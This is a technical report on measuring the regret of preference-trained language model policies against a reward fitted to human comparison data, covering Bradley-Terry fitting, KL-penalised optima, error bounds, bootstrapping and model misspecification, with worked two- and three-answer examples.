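# Evaluating preference-trained policies against a fitted reference when the optimal policy is unknown

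## What has to be measured, and why the optimal policy is unknown

In preference training, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training procedure then makes a language model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. Researchers call the model a policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule that turns a situation (here, the prompt) into an action (the answer). Ideally, evaluators would measure how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. When the preferences come from people, the best policy is unknown because nobody knows the scoring rule that defines it. Evaluators therefore estimate a scoring rule from preference data and measure the policy against the estimate.

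Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one, and answer B is just "It depends on your taste." Most labellers will pick A, though a few may like B's brevity. Each choice is recorded as a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer, and a preference dataset is a large collection of these records.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used data of this kind to build its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team used these to train a starting policy with ordinary supervised learning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave many pairs per prompt. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs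 a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the starting policy towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The score a policy is trained to raise is its training reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the labelled pairs in one step. It has since become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). DPO and the reward-model approach make the same assumption about how a labeller's choice relates to a score.

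### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and makes the chance that a labeller prefers y to another answer y′ depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance. If A scores one point more than B, labellers choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of three points raises that to 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains where the curve comes from. Each option has a hidden value, which a person perceives with some random error, and the person picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors have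 a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the result is exactly the formula above.

The scores themselves have to come from the data, usually by maximum likelihood. For a candidate scoring function r, the fitting procedure looks up the probability that r assigned to each recorded choice and adds up the logarithms:

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

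where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. The maximum likelihood fit is the function with the highest total. If 100 labellers compared the two egg answers and 73 chose A, the best fit would put A ahead by log(73/27), just under one point. Preference datasets seldom hold a hundred verdicts on one pair, so in practice a network has to pool what it learns across thousands of prompts.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding five points to both egg answers leaves every predicted choice the same. Labels can therefore determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The ambiguity is harmless for judging policies, since Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ by a constant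 per prompt have the same optimal policy.

The scale of the scores is harder to determine. Careless labellers pick the better answer less reliably than careful ones, and the fit cannot distinguish carelessness from a small difference in quality. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extra coefficient for the labeller's precision, which an analyst can estimate only if some reward is already known. Most work sets this coefficient to one.

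### The best policy for a given reward

Write r\* for the true reward, the score that the evaluator really wants answers to have. Simply maximising it is not the usual goal. The standard objective also charges the policy for moving away from where it began:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^{\ast}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here π is the policy under evaluation, π₀ is the starting policy, and the expectation is taken over prompts and the answers that π gives. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over the answers that π gives, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. The result is zero when the two policies agree, grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ rarely gives, and becomes infinite if π gives an answer that π₀ never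 would. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Most papers call π₀ the "reference policy" and write it π_ref. It is usually the model after supervised training and before any preference training, and it is not a standard for judging quality. In this report, "starting policy" always means π₀, and "reference" means what an evaluator measures against.

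The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{\ast}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r^{\ast}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal policy takes the starting policy's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r\* = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and for each prompt what remains is

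$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\ast}).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. Maximising penalised reward is therefore equivalent to moving closer to the optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this equivalence by treating the starting policy as a prior belief that the reward updates.

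In the egg example, let A and B be the only possible answers, with true rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose the starting policy gives A 40% of the time, and set β to 0.5. The reward multiplies A's weight by e², about 7.4, and leaves B's unchanged, so the optimal policy gives A 83% of the time and B 17%. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise or lower an answer's starting probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β), so it never rules out an answer that the starting policy could give. A large β keeps the optimal policy close to the starting policy, and a small one lets it put nearly all its probability on the highest-reward answer.

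DPO inverts the same solution to recover a reward from a policy. This reward is β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could write the likelihood of the labels directly in terms of the policy and maximise it without training a separate reward model. A DPO policy still contains a fitted Bradley-Terry reward, in the ratio of its probabilities to those of the starting policy.

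### Regret

Regret is the value of the objective at the optimal policy minus its value at the policy under evaluation, J(π\*) − J(π). When the objective uses r\*, this difference is the true regret. The arithmetic for the egg example follows.

| Policy | Chance of answer A | Expected reward | KL from start | Objective | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
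| Optimal policy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The rearranged objective above gives a second way to compute the last column, because regret equals β times the divergence of the policy from the optimal one. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the general version for tasks with many steps, where the divergences add up over the steps. An evaluator who knew the optimal policy could therefore compute the regret of any other policy without observing any rewards.

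The third row of the table shows why a regret figure should specify whether it includes the penalty. A policy that always gives the better answer earns more reward than the policy that is optimal under the penalised objective, but it still has positive regret because the extra penalty for moving further from the starting policy exceeds the extra reward. If only reward is counted, its regret is −0.17. Both conventions are in use. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines both and notes that in many practical settings the competitor is the penalised optimum, but only the unpenalised result matters. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also measures the gap in expected true reward, without the penalty. The choice can change which method looks good. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm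 whose penalised regret grows very slowly may still do poorly on unpenalised regret.

"Regret" has two other meanings in the same literature. In work on learning by trial and error, it is the running total of the shortfall over every round of training. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses it to measure how far the actions in a stretch of behaviour depart from optimal ones, and proposes that human preferences follow this quantity rather than the sum of rewards.

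### Where a true reward exists, and where it does not

In a simulation, the experimenter specifies the true reward. In part of their work, Knox and colleagues generated preference labels from their own reward function, gave the learning algorithm the labels but not the function, and then used the function to score the learned policy. An experimenter can also test a learned reward by optimising a policy for it and scoring that policy under the true reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) takes this approach, evaluating a fitted reward by the performance of the policy that acts greedily on it.

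Language tasks allow the same approach if a program can replace the human judge. Rafailov and colleagues had models continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier to choose between pairs of continuations. Because the classifier was the true reward by construction, they could plot the reward each method achieved against its distance from the starting policy. DPO did better than PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so a policy trained on the true reward can still fall well short of the optimal policy. The optimum is also hard to compute when r\* is known, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. For text of any length, that sum can only be estimated, which takes a lot of compute. Z(x) isn't needed to compare two policies under a known reward, but it is needed to state how far either one is from the optimum.

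With human data the difficulty starts earlier, because people supply choices and no one can look up the scores behind them. The choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening and training. The choices also depend on who makes them and under what instructions. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. They prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers ultimately cared about. Even a perfect fit to the training labels would therefore have recovered a different reward from the one the evaluation was meant to measure.

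More labels would reduce the noise but not this second problem. There may also be no true score to recover. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that the standard analyses assume that true scores exist, although real comparisons need not come from any process that involves them. An evaluator can still care about some r\* in that case, but the labels are only indirect evidence of it.

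Evaluators therefore use substitutes for the unknown true reward, r\*. Where the task permits, they use a simulation with a known reward. They may also fit a reward to human preference data by maximum likelihood and treat it as r\*. Another option is a gold reward model, a fixed and usually large model that replaces people as both labeller and final scorer. Evaluators may instead use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers, as Rafailov and colleagues did with GPT-4 for summaries and dialogue. Or they may pay for new human labels on the policy's own answers. This was the main test for InstructGPT, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

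These substitutes do not all measure the same thing. Judges and fresh labels normally give a win rate against another model. For example, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but this doesn't show how much better than InstructGPT a policy could have been. A reward function can score any answer, including answers no policy has yet given, so an evaluator can use it to estimate how far a policy is from the best one. On human data, the reward function is itself an estimate, so the regret computed from it is only as accurate as the fit.

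## Fitting a reference to preference data and scoring a policy against it

An evaluator who has preference labels but no true reward can fit a reward r̂ to the labels and use it in place of r\*. The fitted reward and the policy that is optimal under it then serve as the reference. Measured regret is how far a learned policy falls short of that optimal policy under r̂. Many examples come from active preference learning, which studies how to choose which comparisons to label so that a model needs fewer of them. Researchers in this field need to know the right answer to tell whether one selection method learns faster than another, and real preference data does not contain it.

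### From labels to a fitted optimum

The evaluator first has to turn text into numbers, usually with an embedding: a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text, with similar texts getting similar lists. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features built from the embeddings,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \hat\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y),$$

where φ(x, y) is the list of features for a prompt and an answer, and θ̂ holds the fitted weights. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, point out that a pretrained language model with its last layer removed supplies such features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with Gemma-7b-it, an open-weight model from Google, and obtained 3,072 features.

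With a linear reward, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so a standard optimiser will find its maximum. With a neural network, there may be several equally good maxima, and the one the fit reaches can depend on where it started, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*. However, a linear reference does not account for any quality its features leave out. Liu and colleagues warn that a linear reward may miss trade-offs between factuality, style and safety that change with the context.

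Some datasets contain rankings of several answers instead of choices between two. For these, evaluators use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks a favourite from all K answers, then a favourite from those left, and so on. If σ(k) is the answer in place k, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(\sigma \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp \hat r(x, y_{\sigma(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r(x, y_{\sigma(j)})}.$$

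With two answers this is the Bradley-Terry model. The evaluator again chooses the weights that make the recorded rankings most probable.

If only reward counts, the best policy under the fit gives the answer with the highest r̂ for each prompt. If there is a penalty for leaving the starting policy, the best policy is the exponential formula of the previous section with r̂ in place of r\*. Below, π̂ is this penalised policy and Ẑ is the sum that normalises it. Both optima are easy to compute when each prompt has a short fixed list of candidate answers, which is one reason so many experiments use such lists.

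### Measured regret, KL divergence and ranking loss

Let Ĵ be the penalised objective computed with r̂. The measured regret of a policy π is Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π). The previous section's rearrangement of the objective works for any reward and the policy that is optimal for it, so for each prompt Ĵ(π) = β log Ẑ − β KL(π‖π̂). The divergence is zero when π is π̂ itself, which means that the optimum scores β log Ẑ. Subtracting gives

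$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

with both sides averaged over prompts. Han and colleagues prove the same identity as a lemma for the true reward.

Suppose there are two answers, A and B, with fitted rewards 1 and 0, a starting policy that gives each with probability 1/2, and β = 1. The fitted optimum gives A with probability e/(e + 1), so π̂ is (0.731, 0.269). If the learned policy π is (0.6, 0.4), its expected reward is 0.6 and its divergence from the starting policy is 0.020, so its objective is 0.580. The optimum's objective is log((e + 1)/2), or 0.620, so the measured regret is 0.040. The regret also equals β KL(π‖π̂), which is 0.6 log(0.6/0.731) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.269) = 0.040. The order of the policies matters, since KL(π̂‖π) is 0.038.

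With free text, the evaluator can't list every answer and has to sample. Answers drawn from π are enough to estimate Ĵ(π). The optimum's score, β log Ẑ, requires the average of exp(r̂/β) over answers from the starting policy, and a few rare answers with high rewards can make up most of that average. A sample that misses them gives too low a value. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimate of log Ẑ is too low on average even when the estimate of Ẑ is unbiased, so this method tends to understate regret. Ẑ cancels when the evaluator compares two policies on the same prompts, so this error doesn't affect the comparison.

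Researchers who care only about the order of the answers use ranking loss instead, which is the number of pairs of answers that the learned model orders differently from the reference. It doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but every reversed pair counts the same, whether the two answers are close or far apart in quality. Das and colleagues use a third measure, the largest shortfall in reward on any prompt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that it depends only on the worst prompt, and that a model that finds the best of three answers has no shortfall even if it reverses the other two.

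The choice of measure also affects how fast a method appears to learn. Han and colleagues show that penalised regret grows roughly with the square of the error in the policy's parameters, and prove that for DPO it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. For their worst-prompt measure, Das and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks only as 1/√n. The methods and assumptions differ too, so the two rates are weak evidence of which method is better.

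### Simulating the labels from the fit

An evaluator can use the reference in two ways. The evaluator can discard the real labels after the fit and simulate new ones from r̂ to train the methods under test, or train the methods on real labels and use the fitted reward only to score the result.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) used the first design in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. They studied which questions to send to labellers when the budget covers only some of them. Their method, Dope, sets in advance how often to ask each question, so that the answers shown to labellers differ along every direction in the feature space. Two of their experiments used real datasets. They took 2,000 questions, with five answers each, from Nectar, which has 183,000 questions with seven answers each. They took another 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 questions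 with two answers each.

They embedded each question and each answer as 768 numbers, then used a random projection to reduce these to ten numbers for Nectar and six for the Anthropic data. The features were the products of each question number with each answer number, giving 100 features for Nectar and 36 for the Anthropic data. They then fitted the Plackett-Luce weights to the feedback recorded in each dataset and called the result θ\*, the symbol for the true parameter.

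The simulation then used the fitted weights, θ\*, in place of the labellers. In each round, a method picked a question, and the simulation drew a ranking of that question's answers from the Plackett-Luce model with weights θ\*. Each method fitted its own weights to the rankings it had collected and used them to order the answers to all 2,000 questions. Its score was the number of answer pairs it ordered differently from θ\*, divided by the number of questions and averaged over 100 runs.

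On Nectar, the closest competitor was APO, the method of Das and colleagues, extended to longer lists. Dope reached APO's lowest loss in 150 rounds, while APO took 500. On the Anthropic data, Dope matched the best loss of its closest competitors in 300 rounds, while they took 1,000. One of those competitors picked questions at random.

These results show that if labellers follow a Plackett-Luce model with these features and weights, Dope can recover their ordering with about 30% of the rankings that the nearest alternative needs. This is useful evidence about how to choose questions, but the experiment never compares any method's ordering with the original labels, so it doesn't show that the recovered ordering agrees with the people or systems that produced them. Weights that predicted the recorded choices poorly could have served just as well in the simulation. Every method also fits the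 same kind of model that generated its labels, an advantage it would not have with real ones. The experiments did not involve a trained language model, and Mukherjee and colleagues leave reward models for language models to future work.

Fitting the weights to real data is still useful because it sets the difficulty of the problem. In their theory, the chance of misordering a pair falls exponentially with the number of rounds times the square of the gap between the two rewards, so small gaps make learning slow. Fitted weights produce gaps that some dataset supports, rather than gaps the experimenter happened to draw. In a companion experiment with random features and random weights, Dope reached its competitors' best loss in 60 rounds instead of 100, a smaller saving than on the real datasets. That experiment changed both the features and the weights, so the lack of fitted weights may not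 explain the smaller saving.

### Learning from real labels

Other papers on choosing comparisons have mostly used known rewards in simulations and some other standard on real data. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) extended Dope to much larger sets of answers. Their simulation used real questions and answers but drew the weights at random, much as Wu and colleagues drew the true reward. A second experiment used two search datasets that rank 100 answers to a question, and took the recorded ranking as the truth. This needs no fitted reference, but few preference datasets contain complete rankings.

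Liu and colleagues reported regret only in simulation. For real data they used PRISM, in which people score answers numerically, and converted the scores into 42,306 choices. Since the true weights were unknown, they measured how often the learned reward agreed with held-out choices. They also used the learned reward to pick one of the two to four answers to each question, then averaged the human scores of the picked answers. When labels were collected 50 at a time, this average was 69.7 with their method and 68.7 with random selection. An evaluator who has such scores can measure regret over the listed answers directly, by subtracting the human score of the picked answer from the highest human score.

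When a dataset records only people's choices, researchers usually score policies with a reward model that someone else has fitted. Das and colleagues treated an existing Mistral-7B reward model as the true reward for Anthropic's dialogue data. The policy trained on actively chosen comparisons scored higher than the one trained on randomly chosen comparisons on about 60% of 2,000 test prompts. Zhao and Jun trained on recorded human choices from the same dataset. Besides testing accuracy on held-out choices, they used each learned reward to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two outside reward models. They reported their method's gain over a rival as a percentage of the rival's gain over random picking. Multiplying all the scorer's rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't depend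 on the arbitrary scale of fitted rewards.

| Experiment | Labels used for learning | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, Nectar and Anthropic data | Simulated from a reward fitted to real labels | The same fitted reward |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues, simulation | Simulated from random weights | The same random weights |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues, search data | Recorded rankings | Recorded full ranking |
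| Liu and colleagues, PRISM | Choices derived from human scores | Held-out choices and human scores |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue | Recorded choices | An existing reward model |
| Han and colleagues, synthetic | Simulated from a known reward | True regret |
| Han and colleagues, dialogue | Recorded choices | GPT-4.1 as judge |
| Zhao and Jun, dialogue | Recorded choices | Held-out choices and two reward models |

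The meaning of measured regret depends on where the preference labels come from. If the fitted reward r̂ is used to generate them, it is the true reward of the simulated world, and measured regret is true regret in that world. Labels from people reflect a reward other than r̂, if they reflect one at all, so measured regret can be too high or too low.

### How far measured regret can be from true regret

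Let J be the penalised objective under the true reward and π\* its optimum. Adding and subtracting the fitted objective at both policies, and at π̂, splits the true regret into four parts:

$$J(\pi^{\ast}) - J(\pi) = \big[J(\pi^{\ast}) - \hat J(\pi^{\ast})\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^{\ast}) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is never positive, because no policy scores higher than π̂ under the fitted objective. The third is the measured regret. In the first and the last, both objectives charge the same penalty for the same policy, so the penalties cancel and only the rewards remain. Dropping the second bracket gives

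$$\underbrace{J(\pi^{\ast}) - J(\pi)}_{\text{true regret}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi)}_{\text{measured regret}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\ast}}[r^{\ast} - \hat r]}_{\text{undervaluation of } \pi^{\ast}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^{\ast}]}_{\text{overvaluation of } \pi}.$$

True regret is at most the measured regret, plus the amount by which the reference undervalues the optimal policy, plus the amount by which it overvalues the learned one. The bracketed term dropped to get this bound equals −β KL(π\*‖π̂) by the KL identity, so the bound is exact when the fitted optimum is the true one. The bound also holds without the penalty. If r̂ is never off by more than ε, true regret exceeds measured regret by at most 2ε.

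In the earlier example with two answers, the fitted rewards are 1 and 0. If the true rewards are 2 and 0, the true optimum gives A 88% of the time, and the learned policy (0.6, 0.4) has a true regret of 0.254, over six times the measured regret of 0.040. The reference undervalues the optimal policy by 0.881 and the learned policy by 0.6, which counts as an overvaluation of −0.6. The bound on the true regret is therefore 0.040 + 0.881 − 0.6 = 0.321. A ranking loss would have detected no error, since the true reward, the fitted reward and the learned policy all put A first.

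The two error terms have no meaning separately, because preference labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding one point to every fitted reward lowers the undervaluation of π\* by one and raises the overvaluation of π by one, so their sum is unchanged. It also raises the best attainable score by one, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They remove the ambiguity by requiring the average reward to be zero under some fixed policy. Reporting the terms separately requires such a convention.

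The terms also differ in how easy they are to check. An evaluator can sample answers from the learned policy and ask people about them. Because the optimal policy can't be sampled, the evaluator has to estimate its undervaluation from assumptions or by searching for good answers that the reference scores too low. If the aim is only to decide which of two learned policies is better, the optimal policy is irrelevant and only errors on the two policies' own answers matter.

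Measured regret can be zero while true regret is large. Das and colleagues give an example with two answers per prompt and two features. On all the prompts but one, the better answer scores higher on the first feature by the same amount, and the second feature makes no difference. On the remaining prompt, the better answer scores lower on the first feature but higher on the second by a larger margin. A learner that samples a few prompts at random will probably miss that one, put all its weight on the first feature and pick the worse answer for it. Its policy is optimal under the reward it fitted, so its regret against that reward is zero, and all of its true regret comes from the error terms.

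### Choosing the data, the penalty and the error bars

If the methods under test will train only on simulated labels, the evaluator may as well fit the reference to the whole dataset, since a larger sample gives a more precise fit. If the policy trains on real labels, the evaluator needs to fit the reference to different ones. Otherwise, several careless labels that favour the same answer can raise both the policy's probability of giving that answer and the reference's score for it. Splitting the data by prompt is safer than splitting it by comparison, because two comparisons for the same prompt often share an answer.

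Regularisation, which adds a term to the fit to discourage extreme weights, affects regret more than it affects rankings. Mukherjee and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared length of the weight vector so that the fit has a unique solution even with few labels. Such a penalty shrinks the rewards, and halving every reward changes the optimum of the penalised objective in the same way as doubling β. The next table shows the effect on two policies in the two-answer example, with β still at 1.

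| Fitted reward gap between A and B | Chance of A under the fitted optimum | Measured regret of a policy giving A 60% of the time | Measured regret of a policy giving A 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.254 | 0.000 |

All three references rank A first, but they rank the policies differently. An evaluator who reports regret should therefore choose the penalty strength whose fit best predicts held-out choices, and show the result for several strengths.

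Limits on the weights have a similar effect. Mukherjee and colleagues assume in their theory that the weight vector and every feature vector have length at most one. Two rewards can then differ by at most two points, so labellers simulated within these limits would reverse even the clearest pair about 12% of the time. Some penalties alter the reference more directly. When Cen and colleagues learn from a fixed dataset, they penalise reward functions under which the best policy would score highly, which keeps training cautious. Fitting a reference with the same penalty would lower the best policy's score, which the evaluator uses to measure regret.

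Evaluators sometimes fit the labellers' reliability as well. Liu and colleagues sorted PRISM's annotators into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, then jointly estimated the reward and how consistently each group chose on each topic. Only relative reliability can be estimated, so they set each group's value for the first topic to one. They then treated the estimates as fixed. In a simulation, adding errors to these values while selecting comparisons did little harm to the learned policy, but that doesn't show how such errors would affect a reference used for scoring.

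The error bars in published comparisons usually leave out the uncertainty of the reference. The 100 runs of Mukherjee and colleagues show how results vary when the simulation draws new labels from the same θ\*. Zhao and Jun note that their 50 runs differ only in how they split the data, because each pair in the dataset has one fixed label. Neither set of runs measures how much r̂ would change with another sample of labellers. A rough calculation suggests that the change can be large. When a Bradley-Terry model with 36 weights is fitted to 2,000 choices, the typical standard error of a reward gap is 0.27 or more under large-sample theory. The order of any pair with a smaller fitted gap is therefore quite uncertain.

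The bootstrap is a simple way to include this uncertainty. The evaluator draws prompts from the fitting data with replacement to make a sample of the original size, refits the reward, recomputes the optimum and scores the policies again. A few hundred repetitions show how much each policy's regret varies. If each labeller judged many prompts, the evaluator should resample labellers too, since one person's errors tend to be similar. To compare two policies, it's better to take the difference in regret within each repetition, because much of the error in the reference affects both policies alike.

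Noise in the fit also biases measured regret. If the errors in r̂ average to zero over repeated samples and the policy was trained on separate data, both error terms in the bound average to zero, so the average measured regret is at least the true regret. Noise makes such a policy look worse than it is because the fitted optimum favours answers whose scores the noise happens to raise. A policy trained on the same labels as the reference can favour those same answers and look better than it is.

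Resampling measures only the error from having too few labels. If people's choices don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, the fit still converges to the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these scores can depend on which pairs the labellers saw, however many labels there are.

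## What the fitted reference measures when its preference model is wrong

An evaluator can compute regret from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores even when people's choices don't follow the model. What that regret measures depends on how the fit trades off errors on different pairs, and on what the labels leave out about the people who chose.

### Where the fit converges

As labels accumulate, the average log-likelihood per label approaches its expected value under the process that produced them, whether or not the model contains that process. Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, writes this expected value as a term shared by every candidate in the model minus the KL divergence of the true distribution from the candidate. Maximising the likelihood therefore means finding the candidate with the smallest divergence, called the KL projection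 of the truth onto the model in the notes. If the model contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and the fit recovers the truth. Otherwise, the fit approaches the candidate with the smallest divergence, provided there is only one.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the usual source for the conditions under which this holds. The limit is well defined, but White warned that it may not equal the quantity the analyst wanted.

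Pukdee and colleagues proved the version for preference labels. Let p(y ≻ y′ | x) be the real probability that a labeller prefers y to y′, and let ρ be the comparison distribution, which records how often each pair of answers goes before the labellers, whoever wins. With unlimited labels, the Bradley-Terry fit is

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

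For each pair, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the real and predicted chances of a win. The fit minimises the average divergence over all comparisons, so a pair that makes up 10% of the comparisons gets 10% of the weight. A pair that nobody compared gets no weight, and its fitted gap comes entirely from other pairs and the features the model uses.

If the Bradley-Terry model is true and the comparisons connect all the answers, the weights don't affect the limit. The right scores bring every divergence to zero, so they are optimal under any weights. When the model is false, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the weights determine which errors remain. Two teams could collect unlimited labels from the same labellers on the same answers and still get different references because they paired the answers differently.

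The usual error bars are also invalid when the model is wrong. White showed that the standard likelihood-based tests no longer hold. The Stanford notes replace the standard variance formula with a "sandwich" estimator, which measures variability from the data instead of deriving it from the model. Like the bootstrap, this estimator covers only the error from having a limited number of labels.

### When scores can represent the choices

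The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the opposite choice. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, 0.2 means 55% and 1.0 means 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two options' scores, so they add across comparisons. If A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 1.0, then A must beat C by 1.2, or 77% of the time.

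Pukdee and colleagues state the condition as a ratio. The model can represent a dataset if and only if some positive function h satisfies

$$\frac{p(y \succ y' \mid x)}{p(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair that occurs. The score is then log h. An equivalent check appears in Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*: the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. A single pair contains no loop, so the model can always fit one pair exactly.

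A correct preference model doesn't ensure that the fitted score measures quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winning and losing answers to each prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the score is log(p₊/p₋). A developer can collect such data by generating one answer with a strong model and one with a weak model, and always recording the strong model's answer as the winner. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer. If the strong model writes longer introductions, long introductions raise the score, whether or not they improve the answer.

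Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the same ratio by working out what DPO converges to without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. When winning and losing answers are drawn independently, DPO multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by (p₊/p₋)^(1/β). If β is 1 and the losing answers come from the starting policy, the result is the distribution of winning answers.

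The reward family can also be wrong when the preference model is right. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate sources of misspecification in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*. The preference model is wrong if the logistic curve has the wrong shape, or if people's choices don't depend on a difference between two scores at all. The reward family is wrong if r\* exists but no setting of the parameters can produce it, as when a weighted sum of features leaves out factual accuracy. The projection formula covers both cases because it minimizes over whatever rewards the family contains. In the next two examples, every answer has its own free score, so the reward family is not the source of misspecification.

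### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Suppose labellers compare three answers to one prompt. They prefer A to both B and C, with log-odds of 0.2 each, and B to C with log-odds of 1.0. These log-odds fail the loop test because their sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0 instead of zero.

If all three pairs are equally common, the fit gives A a score of 0.52, B 0.63 and C 0, so B ranks first. If the same labellers instead compare A with B in 80% of the data and each of the other two pairs in 10%, the scores are about 0.65, 0.51 and 0, and A ranks first.

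| Comparison | Real chance of a win | Predicted, equal shares | Predicted, 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55.0% | 47.2% | 53.6% |
| A over C | 55.0% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| B over C | 73.1% | 65.3% | 62.4% |

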